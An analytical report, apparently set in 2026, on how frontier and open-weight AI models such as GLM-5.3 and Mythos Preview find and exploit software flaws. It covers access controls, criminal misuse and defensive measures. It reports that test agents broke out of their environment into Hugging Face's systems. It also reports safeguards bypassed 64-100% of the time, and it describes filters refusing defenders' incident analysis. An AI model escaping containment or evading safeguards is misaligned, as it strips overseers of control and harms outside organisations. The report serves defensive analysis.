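Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Instead, it gave selected organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing, because it expected other developers to catch up and wanted defenders to find flaws first. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in the post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical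 software.

The length of that head start depended on how quickly open-weight models caught up. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). On AISI's narrower tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a February model that could rarely turn a Firefox flaw into a working exploit.

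Z.ai trained the next version, GLM-5.3, specifically to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model.

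Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argued open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Small teams have reason to worry that a company will leave them off its access list, but publishing the weights gives attackers the same model. Z.ai published them at the end of August, about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

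### How close is GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview?

In Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, which gave each model ten attempts for every flaw, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview:

GLM-5.3: 50 ÷ 410 = 12.2%

Mythos Preview: 56 ÷ 410 = 13.7%

The gap of 1.5 percentage points could easily be luck, because two equally skilled models would often differ by two points or more over this many attempts. Neither score is comparable with Lee and Brumley's results from May, when Mythos Preview's successes on 18 flaws came to nearly 30% of attempts. Anthropic probably used a harder set-up in September.

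On Anthropic's Binary Exploitation benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of what a program would run next in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Kumari reports that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for new flaws, and found exploitable ones in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network-connected devices. Irregular found that the model had memorised answers elsewhere, but it could not have memorised these new flaws, so they are better evidence than the ExploitBench score of what it could do to software in use today.

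Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so outside assessments are useful. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published one on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

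Irregular tested longer attacks, in which a model must move through a simulated network in several dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Open-weight models have therefore caught up with April's closed models but not with September's.

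*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests, based on Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench, that the alarm may exceed the threat. That was a fair conclusion about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3's 50 successes are a strong reason not to extend it to GLM-5.3.

### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past these safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular also reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

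Stronger refusals would help less than these figures suggest. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those resist clever prompts. Screening and monitoring also work only where somebody chooses to run them. Z.ai can improve the version it hosts, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

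Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, tried limiting the skill itself. In tests by the American and British institutes, Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits, CAISI reported. For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training, as The Next Web reported in October. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore kept most of the improvement:

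(81 − 33) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = 48 ÷ 57.5 = 83%

Moonshot may have missed some of the attack material, but it is more likely that much of a model's hacking skill comes from being good at programming, which no developer wants to remove. Leaving attack material out of training seems worth doing, and the effect persists in any copy of the weights, but on this evidence it reduces hacking skill by a fairly small amount.

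### When does a laboratory call a model dangerous?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model's cyber ability as High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale. The model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, with no human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target, given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It requires them during development as well for a Critical model, which could do harm before release.

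GPT-5.6 Sol's work with XBOW on Chrome is close to the Critical description because it involved exploiting unknown flaws in a well-defended browser. It does not meet that description because people made the main choices and the work covered one browser rather than "many" systems.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used a different test, which was whether a model could significantly assist high-impact attacks and make them at least ten times cheaper. A model could meet that test even if people still did much of the work.

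OpenAI slowed the development of Astra in August 2026 because, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, it could not rule out that Astra was able to develop functional exploits of the most serious kind. Axios made the stronger claim that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. Irregular later saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's caution was still reasonable, since Astra found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploits.

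### Who gets access?

OpenAI sorts customers by how much it trusts them, through a programme called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August. Approved customers get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. The table gives the rules as of the end of November, according to OpenAI.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
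|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Any customer | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Approved organisations only |
| Main uses | Reviewing and repairing one's own code | Sorting flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised attack tests and controlled research on flaws |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
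| GPT-6.2 Astra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. Customers may not pass it on to their own customers or use it on systems they have no permission to test. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. Paying does not guarantee access, and some safeguards remain even in the Red tier.

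OpenAI has widened access slowly. When Astra came out in September, Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, had access to its full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's "calibration". Nearly three months later, most Blue customers still had Astra with its normal refusals. Defenders outside the Red tier therefore get relaxed refusals only on less capable models.

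Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some blocks for security professionals. According to the security company PromptArmor, the program applied to the Opus and Sonnet models but not to the stronger Fable 5. Researchers reported that Claude still blocked some of their work on the models the program covered.

Governments can also control who uses a model. In June, the US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes how this raised worries about relying on American AI and gave Chinese competitors an opening. Such restrictions work against their own purpose, because customers who fear losing a closed model have a reason to adopt an open one, where nobody can watch for misuse.

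### When the filters stop the defenders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack and wanted to use AI models to help analyse them.

The team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). The Record reports that safety filters blocked the analysis because the material contained exploits and attack commands. The filters could not reliably distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying it out. A defender has to show the model hostile code to ask what it does, and an attacker who wants to improve that code asks much the same question.

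Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* notes that this also kept the attackers' data and any stolen passwords inside the company. PromptArmor points out that Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to accept recording and human review of their interactions. Many organisations could not accept those terms for files full of customers' details, even if the filters let every request through. Customers approved for Daybreak must still arrange separately for OpenAI not to keep their data.

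The case supports Z.ai's argument that defenders benefit from open models, but Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice. A hospital under attack would probably have neither. For most organisations, a hosted model that recognises them as defenders would be more useful.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were also experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models. About three weeks after disclosing the breach, OpenAI introduced the Blue tier, whose listed main uses include responding to attacks. A company that first applies during an attack may still lose time waiting for approval.

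OpenAI's normal filters kept GPT-5.5 from making progress on any ExploitGym task, so refusals can stop a person without approval from getting the help that attackers want most. This benefit shrinks whenever an unfiltered model catches up, but the filters still hinder defenders just as much. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, a filter that blocks what GLM-5.3 can already do mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. Filters on Astra and its successors still deny attackers abilities that they can't get from a model they can download.

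### What have criminals done with it?

Anthropic's record of misuse includes many serious crimes but few attacks of the kind this report describes. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The people behind the cyber operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it had protected more heavily.

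One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It mainly tricked people into handing over access to their accounts. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group's tools included DarkSword, a chain of iPhone exploits, but Anthropic does not say that AI built it.

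Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, relied heavily on stolen credentials. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

An attacker also used a key stolen from one victim's AI account for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Any programme that grants access by customer has this weakness, because a thief with a customer's key can use the access approved for that customer. OpenAI's rule about internet addresses would make a stolen key for GPT-6 Cyber much harder to use.

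The attackers in these cases had little need for a browser exploit. XBOW's Chrome chain cost about $40,000 in model usage and needed specialists, while a stolen password lets an attacker in without any exploit. The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so an AI that helps a little with every task could change it more than one that excels at exploits. Anthropic similarly concludes that the greater risk is attackers working faster and more broadly at every stage. This explains the pattern so far well, but applies less to spies, who may need to reach one careful person whose password they can't steal.

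VulnCheck's figures suggest that attackers have not suddenly begun exploiting a larger proportion of flaws. Clubic reported in November that the number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 for the year, more than twice the total for 2025, and that VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. A steady share of a much larger total is still a large increase, however:

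2026: 100,000 × 1.4% = 1,400 exploited flaws

2025: fewer than 50,000 × 1.4% = fewer than 700

These numbers are rough because the share is approximate and attackers often exploit a flaw long after it is recorded. They cover all kinds of software, and most of the flaws are not in browsers or kernels. A share "near 1.4%" could still mean that attackers exploited twice as many flaws as the year before.

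As of early December 2026, there does not seem to be a confirmed case of a criminal using a browser sandbox escape or root exploit that a model built. The lack of cases is meaningful evidence that this did not happen in the first half of the year, when few people had access to a capable model and Anthropic could monitor the use of its own. It is much weaker evidence for the months since August, because someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with an AI company, and investigators who recover an exploit usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

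Criminals may also benefit without using a model themselves, by copying public exploits that AI helped to build. VulnCheck found that many of the public exploits for the spring's Linux flaws came from AI-assisted work. Investigators would have to trace a copied exploit to its original author to learn that AI was involved.

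## What should defenders change?

These attacks require a flaw, a machine that still has it, a way to reach the faulty code, and something worth taking afterwards. Defenders can act on each of these, but some measures take much more effort than others.

### Finding the flaws first

Mozilla has published a detailed account of using AI models to look for flaws in its own browser. Its developers had experimented for a few years with having models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 read risky code and report what looked wrong. According to Mozilla, too many of the reports were false for the method to work at scale.

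The method became practical when a harness let the model test its own ideas by writing small test cases and running them against Firefox. The harness discards ideas that the model can't reproduce. The team built the harness on its existing fuzzing system. The team first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes while engineers watched and adjusted the instructions. Then it ran many copies in parallel, each in a temporary virtual machine with one file to examine.

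When the model looks for sandbox escapes, it is allowed to change Firefox's code, as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandboxed process. This imitates a content process that an attacker already controls, so the developers can test the second stage of an attack without having the first.

Mozilla published 12 of the resulting reports, and several describe ways out of the process sandbox. In one, a compromised content process could send the more privileged parent process an image to use as wallpaper, and the parent would decode it. This does no harm by itself, so a fuzzer would not detect it, but any flaw in the image decoder would become a sandbox escape. To find the problem, the model had to reason about how far the parent process should trust what it receives.

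PPC Land reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

Mozilla advises other projects to start now with simple instructions and improve them, according to daily.dev. The harness they build will still be useful when a better model arrives, because changing the model is easy. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* describes a simple setup in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a short script to give a model one kernel file at a time. The model found a 23-year-old flaw, and the work also produced several hundred crashes that Carlini hadn't had time to check.

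### Which flaws to fix first

Developers who receive hundreds of reports have to decide which are urgent, and reading the code can make a flaw seem more or less serious than it is. Anthropic's researchers might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw that gives an outsider root if they had only read the code. They learned how serious it was only because they had asked Mythos Preview to write exploits so they could rank the flaws it found.

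Models more often err by overstating severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

Trying to build an exploit for a bug tests how serious it is, which would otherwise be a matter of opinion. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. It caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps and a handful on the next two. It reached the top step, complete control of what the program would run next, in ten fully patched programs. A developer who saw only a list of some 600 crashes would have little idea which ten to fix first.

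Exploits are too expensive to build for every flaw. The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail each took the model less than a day, and cost under $1,000 and under $2,000. At the lower price, exploits for all 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November would cost:

5,087 × $1,000 = about $5.1 million

The actual cost would include many failed attempts. It makes more sense to discard the implausible candidates first, as Mythos Preview did when it picked 40 of 100 Linux flaws.

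A model's failed attempt to exploit a flaw doesn't show that the flaw is safe, because a stronger model may succeed later. Developers can reasonably give the flaw lower priority, but they still have to fix it.

### The repair queue

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the projects' maintainers and knew of fixes for 629.

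Another count of fixes is much lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of individual findings, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had marked only 15 more flaws as fixed since September, while adding nearly 12,000 findings.

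Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains the difference. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. That measure shows much more progress since September, when Garrity's article gave it as 421:

629 − 421 = 208 more fixes

Repairs therefore haven't stalled, but the queue is growing. A message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard as it stood on 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes:

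May: 1,596 − 97 = 1,499 without a known fix

November: 5,087 − 629 = 4,458 without a known fix

Some of these reports were recent, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside firm's review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic's often-quoted accuracy of 94.2% covers only the findings that a firm reviewed, about one in six. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure counts as correct both duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

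The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has received less accurate reports. Of 34 reports from Anthropic that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited assessment. According to Cornelißen, curl now requires reports of low and medium severity to be made publicly.

Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that verifies every finding and supplies evidence for it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. The comparison is rough because Cornelißen chose the projects and could give each one more attention. Even valid reports take time to act on. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that serious flaws took an average of two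 weeks to patch and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Linux's maintainers have a similar backlog. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that each kernel release used to fix around 500 catalogued flaws, but Linux 7.0 fixed about 1,000 and Linux 7.2 more than 1,500. Most are minor or affect obsolete code, but a person still has to review each fix. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that AI had driven between a third and half of one cycle's 648 patches, all low-priority. He wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed". In November, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reported that another developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, would stop reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains.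 Minor fixes can therefore delay serious ones by taking up the same reviewers' time.

Models can take over some of this work. Carlini and colleagues suggest using them to remove duplicate reports, write steps to reproduce a flaw and draft a fix. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux's development, has asked people who report flaws to include a patch with each one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. But under Linux's rules, the person who submits AI-written code is legally responsible for every line, so somebody still has to understand it.

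### Secrecy and faster updates

Developers disagree about whether to hide a fix until users can install it. Under Linux's rules, reporters must treat any flaw found with AI help as public from the start. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explains that several researchers tend to find the same flaw within a day, so secrecy mostly delays the repair. The fix is published without instructions for exploiting the flaw, and the code that triggers it goes only to the maintainers.

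Ament and colleagues, who attacked Firefox with GLM-5.3, instead recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Keeping fixes private suits a browser, because one organisation controls the release and can reach most users within days. Linux has no single release day, since each distribution ships the fix on its own schedule. Posting fixes openly lets more people and automatic tools test them, but attackers can read them too. The agent in the Aftershock study started from this kind of published fix, so the Linux approach works only if distributions and administrators act quickly.

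Carlini and colleagues advise organisations to turn on automatic updates and shorten the deadlines for installing security fixes. They want organisations to treat updates to third-party software components as urgent if they contain security fixes. Software makers usually release fixes outside their normal schedule only when attackers are already using a flaw, and the researchers think this may have to change. Because faster updates mean less testing and more restarts, they also ask for fixes that install without downtime.

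Microsoft fixed 974 flaws in September alone, more than many IT departments can handle. Administrators with limited maintenance hours should prioritize flaws that attackers can reach and that already have an exploit, whatever their official rating.

### Defences that work against unknown flaws

Attackers cannot exploit a kernel flaw they cannot reach, which is why Android's permission rules stopped more attacks in the Aftershock study than the deeper defences did. Server administrators can also limit what attackers can reach. The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues published need an administrative right over networking, which most hardened machines deny to ordinary users. The usual way for ordinary users to get that right is through user namespaces, which the STAR Labs intern's exploit also needs. Turning off user namespaces for ordinary users would probably have stopped all three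 exploits. Anthropic also reported exploits that need no special rights, so this would not stop every attack. Chrome's own sandbox on Linux and some container tools use user namespaces too, so administrators may have to make exceptions.

Deleting code is more thorough. In 2026 Linux's maintainers removed a batch of old drivers and the entire subsystem for ISDN, a digital telephone technology, that together had contained dozens of catalogued flaws. They later removed another driver, vme_user, in response to reports of flaws found by AI. The few people who still use the hardware lose Linux's built-in support for it.

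Copy Fail showed that an attacker in one container can affect the others on the same machine. A company that runs untrusted code for customers can give each one a separate virtual machine instead of a container. An attacker who gains root inside a virtual machine still has to get through the hypervisor, which is usually much smaller than the Linux kernel. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly because each one runs its own kernel.

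Hypervisors have flaws too, even those written in memory-safe languages. Languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors by rejecting code that might contain them or by stopping a program that tries an illegal access. But a hypervisor has to use raw memory addresses to work directly with hardware, and Rust allows this only in code marked unsafe. Mythos Preview found its hypervisor flaw in such an operation, and an attacker could easily have used it to crash the host. Anthropic's dashboard also lists a serious memory flaw in Firecracker, a lightweight hypervisor, but doesn't show whether it is the same flaw.

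Memory-safe languages are still valuable because they let reviewers and models concentrate on the unsafe sections of a program instead of the whole program. However, they do little about logic errors. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found that wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, would accept forged certificates, which would let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Rewriting software in these languages is also slow. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, so its developers would have to start with new code and the parts most exposed to attackers.

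Developers can make existing barriers harder to get past with persistence alone. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the template objects from which JavaScript builds others, in the parent process. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nothing could change them, rather than fixing each case separately. This blocked a whole family of escapes, including ones nobody had found. When Mozilla's developers later read the logs of their own search, they saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed.

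New barriers need the same testing as any other code. A model escaped RLBox, which Firefox uses to confine borrowed libraries, through a gap in the checks on data leaving it. Calif's team got past Apple's hardware memory protection within a week of finding the two flaws it exploited. Developers should also confirm that their existing protections are switched on, which takes little effort. In FreeBSD, a stricter compiler setting would have added the missing check to the faulty function.

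### After a boundary has fallen

On desktop computers with browsers, and on servers that host websites, build software or run customers' code, a local flaw that gives root deserves the same patching deadline as one that an outsider can reach. A compromised renderer or a stolen password may be all the access an attacker needs, and the Aftershock study found that a model can then build the root exploit fairly cheaply. Administrators often postpone fixes for local flaws because the attacker must already be on the machine, which is reasonable for a single-purpose server that only one trusted person can log in to.

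Defenders should also assume that whoever gets root can read everything on the machine, including saved passwords and keys. The damage then depends on what those passwords and keys give access to. An organisation can limit it by using keys that expire within hours, keeping administrators' accounts separate from their everyday ones, and preventing web servers from connecting to the backups. None of this would have helped against Anthropic's Safari attack, which read other websites' data from inside the sandbox. Websites can reduce that risk by asking for a password or security key again before a payment or a change of email address.

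Defenders have to monitor behaviour, because checking the files on disk misses attacks such as Copy Fail. A monitor could detect an ordinary user's process suddenly running as root, or a browser starting a program it has never started before. Anthropic's remote Linux exploit retried for about 48 minutes before it succeeded, long enough for a monitor configured to detect repeated attempts to raise an alarm. Defenders should send logs to another machine immediately, because an attacker with root can erase the local copy.

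More alerts mean more work for people who are already busy, so Carlini and colleagues recommend giving models much of the technical work, including sorting alerts, summarising events, picking out what a person needs to look at, searching for other signs of intrusion and drafting the report afterwards. Security teams should choose the model in advance and test it on hostile code, because commercial filters blocked Hugging Face during its own incident.

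### Priorities for different defenders

The table gives the changes that seem most worthwhile for each group, judging by the attacks so far.

| Who | What to change first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Browser makers | Search the code that handles requests from renderers, and ship each fix soon after it becomes visible | Engineers' time, and less testing before each release |
| Server operators | Remove unused kernel features, fix local root flaws quickly, and separate customers with virtual machines | Restarts, extra memory and some broken software |
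| Other organisations | Update browsers and the applications that contain them automatically, and use short-lived keys | Occasional faulty updates and the work of setting this up |
| Individuals | Install updates at once, restart the browser, and replace phones that no longer receive fixes | Interruptions and the price of a phone |

Many organisations also depend on software that nobody maintains any more. Carlini and colleagues advise them to decide now what they would do if someone found a critical flaw in it. The choices are usually to isolate the system, pay somebody to repair it, or switch it off, and each is much harder to arrange during an attack.

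Individuals can do little about flaws that have no fix yet, but they can avoid running old software that lacks existing fixes. Chrome downloads updates in the background but applies them only after a restart, so a browser left open for weeks may be out of date. Someone who rarely needs a desktop chat application can use the same service in an up-to-date browser instead of running the old copy of Chromium inside the application.

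### Do attackers or defenders gain?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run, based mainly on the history of fuzzing. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. Fuzzers are now a routine defence, and the OSS-Fuzz project runs them on important open-source software. The researchers think models will follow the same path, with developers eventually catching flaws before new code ships. They concede that attackers may gain in the short run, particularly if AI companies release such models carelessly. Mozilla has gone further and argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

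The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect, because a fuzzer only finds crashes. Turning a crash into an attack used to take a specialist, and the shortage of specialists protected everyone else. Models can now do that work too. They also help with repair in a way that fuzzers don't. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by InfoQ, says that fuzzers produce crashes without context, which then remain unresolved for months, while an AI agent can explain how an attacker's input reaches the flaw.

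Models therefore speed up both attackers and defenders, but attackers have fewer steps left. An attacker with a working exploit only has to find a victim, while defenders must still review a fix, release it and get millions of people to install it. In the short run, this favours attackers against anything that updates more slowly than a model can build an exploit, which includes most routers, many phones and much business software. Browsers are better off because they update weekly, although the Firefox experiment shows that even a week can be too long.

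In the long run, a program's security depends largely on whether its flaws run out. A program contains a limited number of them, and its developers see new code before anyone else does. Mozilla plans to have models scan new patches automatically, according to daily.dev, so that fewer new flaws replace the ones it fixes. If this works, each search should find fewer flaws than the one before.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether projects can run low on serious flaws. Alexei Starovoitov, the lead developer of Linux's eBPF code, said in November that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds called this "lovely if true" and thought most other areas had not reached that point. Anthropic's 34 reports to curl had produced six confirmed flaws, all minor, which suggests that a well-kept project can run low on serious ones. Six months after Mozilla's big clean-up, however, Firefox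 159 still fixed 108 high-severity flaws, though no critical ones, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber also found critical flaws that earlier models had missed.

The record of real-world attacks is also inconclusive. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because Anthropic reported those flaws to the people who could fix them, and flaws that attackers' models found first would not be on the list. HotHardware reports that Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using an AI-developed zero-day exploit.

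The table lists observations that would help to decide the matter.

| What to measure | Defenders are gaining if | Attackers are gaining if | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws a new model finds in code that older models have searched | The number falls with each model | It stays level or rises | 81 in Firefox |
| Age of newly found flaws | Most are in recent code | Old ones keep appearing | 18 years for Tencent's Linux flaw |
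| Reported flaws without a known fix | The number shrinks | It grows | 4,458 in Anthropic's count, up from 1,499 in May |
| Time for a fix to reach users | It is shorter than the time to build an attack | It is longer | About a week for Firefox, against 12 to 48 hours |
| Cost of a complete browser attack | It rises even as models improve | It falls | About $40,000 in model charges for Chrome Beta |
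| Zero-days used in real attacks | Fewer each year | Many more each year | 90 in 2025 |

The count of real attacks matters most to victims, but it comes late and misses undetected attacks. The first measurement would be available sooner, and software makers could collect it themselves. Each time a stronger model appears, they could run it on a release that the previous model had already searched, with the same budget, and publish how many serious flaws it found.
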